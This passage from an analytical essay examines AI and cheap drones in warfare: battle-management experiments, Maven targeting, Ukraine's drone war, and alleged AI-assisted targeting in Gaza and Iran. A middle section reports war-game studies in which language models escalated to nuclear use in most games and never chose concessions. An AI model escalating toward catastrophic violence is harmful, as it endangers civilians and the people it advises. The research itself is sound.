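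**Speed and number of options.** The DASH-2 figures in the table imply that the software wrote plans 400 times as fast as people did. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) gives the official gain as 30 times as many options. It also reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At three plans in 16 minutes, people would produce about 11 in an hour, so each company produced more than 500 times as many. The three ratios probably measure different things, and none of them shows how much sooner a commander could act.

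Software that writes plans in seconds moves the bottleneck from writing plans to judging them, because a commander carries out one plan and needs to know that it will work. If an officer took two minutes to check each of the ten plans that software wrote in eight seconds, the checking would take 20 minutes, which is longer than the staff needed to write three plans themselves.

According to the official account of DASH-2, the software was about as accurate as people. But Major General Robert Claude, who helped oversee the work, said that some of the software's plans were not viable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a plan to use infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. Such mistakes are harder to catch than absurd ones. The teams had only two weeks to write the software, and in one case a single adjustment would have raised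 the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

Extra plans help most when their faults are independent. If each plan has a 48 percent chance of working, three independent plans give an 86 percent chance that at least one works. Ten plans from a program that doesn't account for the weather could all fail for that same reason.

DASH-3 produced the most impressive result, and Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, was frank about its limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put people under stress with unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, which the people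 often forgot under pressure. The company that scored 97 percent had carefully reformatted the whole briefing for its program. The organisers also announced the effects of weather themselves, because the simulation could not fully include them.

The headline comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. Henley doesn't say who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. Even so, the gap between 97 and 48 percent is too large to dismiss, and it is a strong reason to give such tools to tired and overloaded staff.

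Sweeney (2025) argues in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* that people beat machines at complex tasks until their workload gets too high, and then do worse than machines even at simple ones. His example is four fighters guarding an aircraft when their tanker moves. Working out when each pair should leave to refuel is easy arithmetic, but it is hard to do while flying and watching for an attack. DASH-3 tested overloaded people, so it probably overstates how much AI would help a rested staff doing familiar work.

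Writing plans is also only one of 13 steps in the air force's description of how to reach a decision. If all the steps took equally long, making this one instantaneous would shorten the whole process by only 8 percent. MASH is better designed in this respect because its results can reflect delays between steps.

Faster planning is useful only if the plans work against an enemy. Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, pointed out that game-playing programs exploit regularities that weather and opponents disrupt in war. They recommended measuring a program's robustness and whether people can understand its advice, as well as how good its answers are. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, goes further and compares overreliance on numerical scores with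 the American "body count" in Vietnam. The comparison is a little harsh for DASH, which did measure whether plans could work, but a count of 6,000 solutions is the kind of number he warns against relying on too heavily.

The DASH experiments mostly speed up steps in an existing procedure, but Experiment 3, which the air force ran over four days in June 2025, went further. Military Times (2025) reports that participants used AI to recommend targets, and that the air force called the exercise the debut of "a novel planning and execution methodology". A trial like this can reach the 180 in the invented example, but without comparison groups it can't show how much of the gain came from the software.

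### A targeting cell of 20

The XVIII Airborne Corps, an American army headquarters that deploys at short notice, began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon in 2020. Soldiers practise finding targets, checking that they are lawful, ranking them and passing them to a unit that can fire. They start with simulations and work up to firing live rounds at practice targets. Their main tool is the Maven Smart System, which gathers data from satellites and other sensors, marks possible targets in images and carries each request through the chain of command.

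Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people and which many consider the most efficient in American military history. If the comparison is even roughly right, it is the best evidence from these trials for Wales's claim that cheap intelligence would be useful at levels of command well above the individual soldier.

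The comparison is loose, though. Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise, but she gives no measure of performance, such as targets per hour or the share correctly identified. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, while the corps was practising. Better satellites and networks would have saved labour even without AI. Some of the labour also moved to contractors, since at least 21 companies helped build the system and their engineers worked beside the soldiers. Even if the true saving were tenfold rather than a hundredfold, it would still be very large.

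Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions about targets in an hour. If 20 people shared the work equally and each decision needed only one person, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough to reject an obvious mistake, but it leaves little time to look for missing context. Exercises can easily measure speed, but they test judgement poorly because practice targets seldom include the ambiguous people and buildings that worried Rogers.

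Some procedures did change during Scarlet Dragon. Probasco describes Maven as working within accepted army doctrine, but the developers revised the software every 90 days, on the same schedule as the exercises, and officers could change how the unit worked as they went. The project also moved from intelligence analysis to artillery, which caused friction between two communities that had previously worked separately. Soldiers learned to switch off algorithms that became less accurate, for example in different weather.

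The exercises have since widened. A general in the corps told MeriTalk (2024) that Scarlet Dragon had started as "just a fires exercise". The U.S. Department of War reported that by December 2025 it included a large drone that released smaller ones. Rogers's argument implies that a successful project would repeatedly adjust its tools and methods in this way. But the corps had no comparison unit that got Maven and kept its old methods, so nobody can say how much the new methods added.

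### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers also use war games to test whether cheap AI could help leaders decide whether to fight. Studies in 2024 found that language models tended to escalate, and in one study the models were more aggressive than national-security experts playing the same US–China crisis. Newer studies cover nuclear decisions in more detail.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents could make an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

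Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 86 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above tactical use, so some of these crossings may have been threats. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

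Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight and crossed the tactical threshold every time. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. The rules may also help explain the lack of concessions, since every game ended with a winner and a player gained little by settling.

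*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight AI models on 151 expert-written scenarios. The researchers varied the countries and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting roughly 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. They chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 percent of their crisis answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use more than 1.9 percent of the time.

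Repetition explains some of the difference from Payne's results. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2 percent chance of nuclear use on each turn would add up to about 28 percent over a game. The rest probably comes from how rivals retaliate and losing sides run out of time in his games. A model's tendency to escalate therefore depends heavily on the situation a researcher puts it in.

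The main reason to doubt that simulated crises predict real advice is that a model commands a country in the game, whereas a ministry might use it to summarise cables or compare options that people have written. Jensen and colleagues say they did not intend their multiple-choice format to reproduce real use. Models may also recognise a fictional crisis and follow the conventions of the strategy books and thrillers in their training data.

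This objection applies less to the finding on consistency. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, although only the order of the options had changed. Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which might be sensible or might be a stereotype. Human experts disagree with each other too, but an officer who asks a model once can't see that asking again might have produced different advice. Asking several times is inexpensive and would at least reveal the disagreement.

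Neither study included a staff that received the advice, so there were no staff procedures to keep or change. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of nuclear use, so the effect on those people is the important thing to measure. An experiment could give many staffs the same crisis and provide some of them with a model. Some of the staffs with a model could also be allowed to reorganise their discussions around it, for example by having one model argue for a concession and another argue against it.

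## The war in Ukraine: cheap drones and the changes around them

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence so far on what happens when precision weapons become cheap. Both armies use them in numbers that no exercise could reproduce, against an enemy who, unlike one on a training range, changes his methods every few months. The war is weaker evidence on cheap machine intelligence, because people still fly most of the drones.

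### Numbers, prices and casualties

Scharre (2026) reported in June that Ukraine makes about four million drones a year. It built nearly two million in 2024, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's CSIS study, based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. The most common Ukrainian-built type is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video and usually crashes into the target. An ordinary one costs a few hundred dollars.

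Russia's long-range attack drones, which derive from the Iranian Shahed, are larger and more expensive. Scharre puts the cost of a Shahed at $35,000 but notes that some recent estimates are as low as $7,000. Russia launched about 55,000 one-way attack drones in 2025, around five times as many as the year before, according to Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine* (2026).

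By most estimates, drones caused between 70 and 80 percent of recent casualties. Ukraine's General Staff put Russia's losses in September 2026 at 46,230 soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded, and attributed 32,739 of them, or 71 percent, to drones (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). The defence ministry says a state technology agency verifies each drone hit on video. This makes hits harder to invent, but it may also inflate the drones' share, because artillery shells carry no cameras to record their hits. Units also have good reason to document their drone hits, because verified hits earn them points they can exchange for more drones and other equipment.

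Russian military doctors, who had no reason to exaggerate the effect of Ukraine's drones, found much the same when they questioned about 6,000 wounded soldiers, according to iStories' *Three Quarters of Russian Military Injuries in Positional Warfare Are From UAVs* (2025). Drones had injured more than 75 percent of them, artillery 20 percent and small arms 4 percent. However, the survey covers only periods of static fighting and leaves out men who died before they reached a doctor.

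*Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (AzVision, 2026) reports that Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, attributed 70 to 80 percent of casualties on both sides to drones. The bureau may have relied partly on Ukrainian reports, so the Russian survey is better corroboration. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) quotes a higher figure from Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, but he was counting strikes, and several strikes may hit the same truck or an empty dugout.

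### Who flies the drone and who chooses the target

Under remote control, a pilot flies the drone all the way to the target. With final guidance, a pilot finds and chooses the target, and software steers the drone over the last stretch. With machine selection, software searches an area, picks a target and attacks it without human approval. Wales's machine gun would have needed machine selection.

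Remote control is still the most common way to fly drones in the war. Scharre wrote in June 2026 that most drones were remotely piloted or used simple automation, such as flying between points on a map. He added that many Ukrainian drones could guide themselves over the last several hundred metres to a target if jamming cut the link to the pilot. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many drones can do this.

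Drones seem to select their own targets rarely, if at all. Bondar told Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in early 2025. In September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN still reported, in *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication"), that AI could help drones navigate and recognise targets but could not fully replace the operator.

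In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS describes this as Ukraine's first fully unmanned operation. It was less autonomous than that sounds, because people steered all the machines from a distance and the assault still depended on their judgement.

### What a guidance module buys

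The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its final-guidance module, a camera and a small computer with software, costs $50 to $100. If an FPV drone costs $500, which is a convenient round figure, a $100 module raises its price by a fifth. Operators and manufacturers gave CSIS the success rates below, from which the other columns follow:

| | Successful missions | Drones per success | Cost per success |
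|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pilot | 10–15% | 7–10 | $3,300–5,000 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3 | $1,000–1,700 |
| With final guidance | 70–80% | 1–2 | $750–860 |

On these figures, a $100 module cuts the cost of a successful attack by about 80 percent. CSIS also reports that guided systems often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is probably the same estimate in another form, because it follows almost exactly from the percentages.

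The success rates come from people who build or use the systems, and CSIS describes no test in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without the module. A "success" can also be as little as hitting a tank anywhere within a reasonable radius and leaving it damaged but repairable. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanised Brigade, whose unit had tried AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and bad at following vehicles over rough ground.

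The 70 to 80 percent figure may also leave out drones that never got close enough to lock on. Suppose half of all drones fail before the pilot sees a target, and guidance raises success after that point from 25 to 75 percent. Success over the whole mission then rises from 12.5 to 37.5 percent, a threefold gain instead of a sixfold one.

At these prices, the module pays for itself if it raises the success rate from 12.5 percent to anything above 15, so it would be worth buying even if the claims were badly exaggerated. Poor value therefore doesn't explain why it was little used in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones. Part of the explanation is that engineers had to adjust each new type of drone by hand. One company told CSIS that fitting its system took between several weeks and a month.

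Further falls in the price of computing will matter much less than the fall that has already happened. A $100 module is a sixth of the price of a $600 drone, so by the bottleneck bound, free modules would let an army buy at most 1.2 times as many drones for the same money. The large gain came when a computer that could follow a moving truck became small and cheap enough to put on an expendable drone.

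### What drones did to movement

Drones threaten anyone who moves near the front. In October 2025 vehicles could hardly move within 15 kilometres of it, according to CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*. By June 2026 this "kill zone" was 15 to 25 kilometres deep, according to *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign* (2026), a paper from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW). Neither army could gather enough infantry or heavy equipment for a breakthrough within 30 kilometres of the front.

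Both armies responded by spreading out. A Ukrainian military spokesman said in September that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults because drones that cost far less would quickly find and hit them. Infantry now move in very small groups, and reaching a position has become one of the most dangerous parts of a mission. A soldier near Pokrovsk said that in July 2025 Russian drones were hitting two or three Ukrainian vehicles a day on one road there, and that troops had to carry supplies in on foot. ISW collected his account and similar ones.

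The Russian doctors found that the time it took wounded soldiers to reach surgery had tripled to 14.5 hours, and Reuters reported that some Ukrainian evacuations took three days, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). Ukrainian soldiers told the Kyiv Independent that carrying out a fully equipped comrade was suicidal, and that Russian troops monitoring Ukrainian radios sent drones as soon as they heard the word "evacuation".

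Ground robots now do some of this work. Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 203,000 robot supply and evacuation missions in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast—and 203,000 Missions Prove It*. The count comes from state media and doesn't show how many missions failed. The manufacturer Tencore claims that its autonomy module saves more than 30 percent of ground robots, based on combat units' statistics (Militarnyi's *TENCORE's Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026)). The claim is plausible because a robot that can continue or return when its link fails should survive more often, but a fair comparison would have to send robots with and without the module along equally dangerous roads.

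Organisation changed along with the equipment. In 2024 Ukraine made its drone force a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, and Russia later copied the idea, according to Forces News (2026). A separate branch can train pilots and buy equipment without competing inside an infantry or artillery command. In December 2025 the Ukrainian branch made about 13,000 of the 35,000 hits on Russian soldiers that Ukraine claimed for its drones, according to Kabachynskyi, and drone units elsewhere in the armed forces made the rest.

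Ukraine's then commander-in-chief wanted the new branch to inflict up to 50,000 casualties a month by the end of 2026. The branch claimed 2,699 infantry killed or wounded in the first five days of October, a rate of about 17,000 a month (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*). That was a steep rise from the summer but only a third of the target.

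The makeup of combat units has changed too. In *Drone Assault and the Future of Maneuver in the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a podcast of August 2026, Oleksandr Nastenko told Michael Kofman how his assault regiment pairs a small infantry force with a large drone component. This is a new operational concept in the strict sense, and it does not come with the purchase of drones.

### Jamming, cable and interceptors

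Remote control depends on a radio link, so both armies jam it. Small jammers protect roughly 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position, CSIS reports, and larger ones cover much more ground. A pilot can therefore fly a drone almost all the way to its target, then lose the link and miss. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who then commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Ukrainian jammers often interfered with Ukrainian drones too.

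Fibre-optic drones avoid radio jamming without AI. Each unrolls a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries video and instructions in place of a radio signal. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable adds weight, limits range and may snag or break, but it keeps a skilled pilot in control until the end of the flight, which helps against a target that hides or swerves.

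Final guidance is the other answer to jamming. The pilot locks onto the target from outside the jammed area, and the drone flies the rest of the way alone. At 20 metres per second, it crosses 300 metres in 15 seconds, and the software only has to steer it to the locked target. A small, cheap computer is much better suited to this narrow task than to searching a village for soldiers. The two answers are partly substitutes, since a drone with an intact cable gains less from being able to finish the flight by itself.

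The fiber-optic cable is a problem for Wales's argument because a large part of the National Guard used it to solve a problem that AI can also solve. We don't yet know which method works better per dollar. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reported that both sides had adopted the cable and that countermeasures were already in development. If those work, demand for autonomy should rise even if the price of computing stays the same.

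Long-range drones went through a similar sequence with satellite navigation. Ukraine jams the satellite signals. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) cites a Ukrainian defence adviser who says Russia has now given some of its Geran attack drones stored pictures of the ground to compare with what their cameras see. Some Ukrainian long-range drones navigate the same way. Jamming can no longer be the main defence against such drones, so the defender has to shoot them down.

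Shooting down Shaheds with ordinary air-defence missiles is ruinously expensive. A $4 million Patriot missile costs more than 100 times as much as a $35,000 Shahed. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Ukraine developed interceptor drones as an alternative. Russia, meanwhile, sent faster, jet-powered drones as well as conventional ones. Scharre puts the price of one interceptor, Merops, at about $15,000. If it hits half the time, each drone shot down costs an average of $30,000 in interceptors. That is slightly less than the higher estimate of a Shahed's price but more than four times the lower estimate. A government may gladly pay that to protect a power station, but if the lower estimate is right, the attacker still has the economic advantage.

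Interceptors depend on warning, because crews have to know where to wait. Ukraine increasingly requires new drones and sensors to feed a shared picture of the battlefield, and a network that listens for aircraft already contributes to one. On 6 December 2026 Ukraine's new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that his forces were shooting down 80 percent of Russia's jet-powered drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). He called the remaining 20 percent, or 200 of every 1,000 launched, "a bloody awful situation for us".

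### Precise mass: revolution or attrition?

Michael Horowitz calls large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons like these *precise mass*. He told Sierra, in *Autonomous Ukraine*, that the world had entered an era of precise mass and that Ukraine was its best illustration. Armies used to choose between many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate ones, and even in the 1991 Gulf War most bombs were unguided.

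Some analysts think this is a revolution. The strategist T. X. Hammes saw "a genuine military revolution" in Ukraine's drones, AI and quick use of commercial technology (quoted in Vandenbroeck). Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that cheap drones create a "mass effect" that upsets the old principle of concentrating forces. The empty roads behind the front and the disappearance of tanks from assaults support this view. The war at sea is stronger evidence. Ukraine had almost no navy, but by Scharre's count it sank 13 Russian ships in two years with drone boats and anti-ship missiles.

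Biddle argued the opposite in *Back In the Trenches* (2023). He accepted that some tools were new but wrote that their results mostly were not, because armies adapt and each countermeasure reduces the net effect. Tank losses were also heavy in the world wars, he noted, and armies kept using tanks. Pettyjohn reached a similar conclusion in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* (2024), and a Hoover Institution essay treats the drones as the maturing of ideas from the late nineteenth century.

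The strongest evidence for Biddle's view is that the war has been positional since late 2023, as the Western Front was for most of the First World War. Artillery caused most of the casualties in that war. Drones now cause 70 percent of them in Ukraine, so they have taken over artillery's role without changing how the war goes. The Latvian service made a related judgment that drones make the fighting more dynamic locally but a strategic breakthrough less likely.

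But the evidence in these early assessments is now dated. Pettyjohn's full study, CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), covers the fighting only up to September 2023. Drones caused under 10 percent of casualties at the start of the war, and the kill zone has since grown deep enough to stop supply trucks as well as assaults. Troops in Ukraine survive by dispersing much further than Biddle's modern system requires, but neither army has been able to break through this way. Biddle could reasonably argue that both armies lack the necessary skill, but the other explanation is that this skill is no longer enough.

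I think tactics on land have changed radically, while the outcome so far resembles that of older wars of attrition. Kasapoglu combines the two views in this dispute similarly, describing a new kind of robotic warfare in which manoeuvre depends more than before on first wearing down the enemy's sensors, guns and supplies. The label matters less than the mechanism, which is that Russia and Ukraine got precise mass at almost the same time.

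### Airframes, computing and skill

The timing helps separate the effect of cheap aircraft from that of machine intelligence. The Russian doctors published their 75 percent figure in March 2025, when AI-enhanced drones were still very scarce. If all 10,000 that Ukraine began buying in 2024 had flown that year and succeeded 75 percent of the time, while the other two million or so drones succeeded 12.5 percent of the time, the AI drones would have made about 3 percent of the successful attacks. Volunteers may have fitted extra modules that the official number doesn't include, but final guidance probably explains only a small part of the drones' rise.

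The number of drones explains much more. At four million a year, Ukraine builds about 333,000 drones a month, or ten for each Russian soldier its drones killed or badly wounded in September. That ratio suggests how much waste a cheap airframe allows, though it is not a hit rate, because many of the drones scout, carry supplies or attack vehicles.

Cheap computing is partly responsible for the airframe, however. A small computer adjusts the speed of an FPV drone's four motors many times a second, and without it no pilot could keep the aircraft steady. The camera and video link also depend on cheap chips. This supports Wales's premise that falling computing prices would matter in war, but the chips mostly handled routine tasks, and a person supplied the intelligence.

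A highly skilled drone pilot still succeeds about three times as often as a typical one, according to estimates CSIS collected. Final guidance reduces that difference, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use some automated systems in between 30 minutes and a day. If guided drones succeed 75 percent of the time whoever flies them, the complementarity formula from the theory of military change, with piloting skill in place of doctrine, gives 75 − 75 − 40 + 12.5 = −27.5. The negative result means that guidance substitutes for piloting skill. It probably doesn't substitute for skill in choosing targets, coordinating with infantry or noticing that the enemy has changed frequencies, though nobody has measured this.

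### What one war can show

Each army's adaptation hides the effect of the other's. If a new Ukrainian drone doubles Russian losses and Russia's copy doubles Ukrainian losses, the front may not move. Under Lanchester's square law, multiplying both sides' effectiveness by the same amount makes soldiers die faster but doesn't change who wins. A stalemate is therefore poor evidence that a technology has had little effect, or that it will have little effect when one side adopts it faster than the other.

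We also can't compare this war with the same war fought without drones. Kofman stresses in *The Russia-Ukraine War* that the outcomes of important battles, especially early ones, were not inevitable, and that the capacity to make ammunition and repair equipment shaped the fighting throughout. Ukraine urgently needed drones because it was short of soldiers. An army with plenty of shells, or with control of the air over the enemy's launch sites and factories, might have bought fewer drones and used them differently. In *"We Fight Differently" Is Not a Plan*, Andreasen (2026), an American who watched the drone war from Kyiv, warns his own country's army against relying on that argument. His warning is reasonable, because an army that expects to win the air war quickly still needs a plan in case it doesn't.

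Selective reporting weakens some conclusions more than others. Both governments publicise successes, and manufacturers publish the percentages that sell their products. The finding that drones cause a large share of casualties holds up fairly well, because Russian doctors and Ukrainian staff officers would have biased it in opposite directions. The claimed gain from final guidance has no such check. Ukraine probably has much of the data needed to test it, since its units already upload videos of their hits for verification. If they also recorded every launch, the distance at which the link failed and whether the drone had a guidance module, analysts could compare similar attacks by the same pilots, including those that missed.

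## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

In Ukraine, the aircraft were cheap and people supplied most of the intelligence. Israel and the United States relied heavily on expensive jets and missiles in Gaza and Iran, but used software for much of the analysis behind their choice of targets. These wars are therefore good tests of Wales's claim that cheap intelligence would be useful "all the way up the chain". Software made it much quicker to find and propose targets, but it's far less clear that the extra speed helped either country to win.

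### From raw data to a proposed target

The Maven Smart System, which the XVIII Airborne Corps tested in its exercises, is the best-documented system of this kind. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes what it does, partly from a talk by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley. In outline, the process has five steps:

1. The system gathers radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and older records, and puts them on one map.
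2. It marks possible targets. Officers can also ask for a list of one type, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance.
3. It suggests which unit should strike each target, with which weapon and from which direction.
4. An officer approves or rejects the proposal.
5. After the strike, the system goes through the damage reports and produces a new list.

Stanley said that commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems to do this.

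The main risk depends on the type of target. With a moving target, such as a missile launcher, the software may misidentify what the camera sees. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad conditions, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are now old. With a fixed target, such as a barracks, the location may be accurate but the description out of date.

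### Gaza

Israel's military has openly described one system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), which recommends places to attack. In November 2023, the military's website said that the Gospel helped produce targets quickly and that human analysts checked its recommendations. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the newspaper Ynet earlier that year that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that in the 2021 war the system produced 100 a day and the army attacked half of them.

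The Israeli magazine +972 compared the number of targets that Israel attacked in several campaigns. The last column follows from its figures:

| Campaign in Gaza | Targets attacked | Days | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| October–November 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Israel attacked fewer targets a day in 2021, using the Gospel AI targeting system, than it did in 2012 without it. The pace tripled only after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, when the government's aims and its tolerance for civilian deaths also changed. The software may have made the higher pace possible, but these figures are poor evidence that it caused the increase.

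The most serious allegations concern a second system, Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. They come from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to Yuval Abraham of +972 in April 2024. The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score for how likely they were to be a militant, and at one stage marked up to 37,000 people. An internal check of a sample had found Lavender right about 90 percent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man. Another program sent an alert when marked men went home, and the air force often bombed them there at night with their families. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

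The military disputes much of this. It told the *Guardian* that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. No outsider has been able to inspect the system or its error rate. The reported limits on civilian deaths have better support. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported, based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law.

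If the officers' figures are right, the review was far too weak. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, the system would have wrongly marked 3,700 people. A reviewer who checked only each person's sex would catch hardly any of the men among them.

Part of the officers' account resembles what Wales expected from a fall in price, but the army also changed its policy. In earlier wars, the only militants it bombed at home were senior commanders, because such strikes often killed whole families and the law requires civilian harm to be proportionate. After 7 October, it extended the practice to the lowest ranks. Checking one man's identity and finding his home had taken officers a lot of work, and software made it quick enough to do for tens of thousands. Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American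 Military Muddling*, blames officers' deference to software for much of the killing of civilians in Gaza. That explanation seems incomplete, because people decided that junior militants were worth attacking at home and how many bystanders could be killed, and then used the software to apply those decisions thousands of times.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The first phase ended on 8 April, but fighting resumed in the summer, with pauses between rounds of strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported in late November that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz.

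American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition struck over 150 in its first 24 hours, according to Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*. Maven accounts for only part of the difference, because guided weapons were scarce in 1991 and one aircraft can now hit several targets in a flight.

The software's contribution is clearer before the strike. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the Pentagon, who said that image recognition had raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes Claude's job as quickly scanning and summarising documents. Scharre thinks the campaign was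 probably the first significant use of language models on a battlefield, and says that AI helped to rank targets and plan strikes while commanders redirected aircraft in mid-flight. (Anthropic has since lost its military work in a dispute over limits on how the Pentagon could use its models.)

But the actual pace of strikes fell quickly. Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, put the total at 5,500 after 11 days, which leaves about 450 a day after the first. The White House counted more than 13,000 after 38 days, or about 280 a day over the last 27. At 5,000 a day, Maven's users could have processed all 13,000 targets in less than three days. The official may have been counting only one step of the work, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something other than target processing limited the pace. Just Security mentions munitions, crews and the number of flights aircraft can make.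 By July, targets were also running short. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, reportedly told Washington that the list had been "mostly exhausted". Making Maven ten times faster would probably have changed little by then, except against launchers and other targets that move.

### The school in Minab

On the first day, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon had not published its own investigation by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The fullest account of the causes comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in that investigation.

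The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American records still listed it as military. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises Bloomberg's findings. Walls had separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite picture showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist from the team reviewed the site. Maven included the school among its recommended targets. Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

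Erfan's headline overstates the case against AI. Albergotti's sources, former officers and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the analysts who had built the target list over many years. They thought AI would have been less likely to make this error, because comparing old and new pictures or searching the internet would have revealed the school. Officials also told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Albergotti wrote six months before Bloomberg's findings, but the accounts are consistent. People created the false record, and a fast process then carried it through to a strike. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues similarly that AI amplifies existing failures.

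Arquilla calculates that 500 targets a day leaves just under three minutes for each, but this assumes that one person reviewed every target in turn. Many people worked at once, and staff had known about many fixed sites for years. The better argument about speed is that more strikes mean more mistakes, even at the same error rate. If one record in 1,000 contains an error that nobody catches, an air force will on average act on such an error every ten days if it strikes 100 targets a day, and every day if it strikes 1,000. If haste also makes reviewers miss more errors, mistakes increase faster than strikes.

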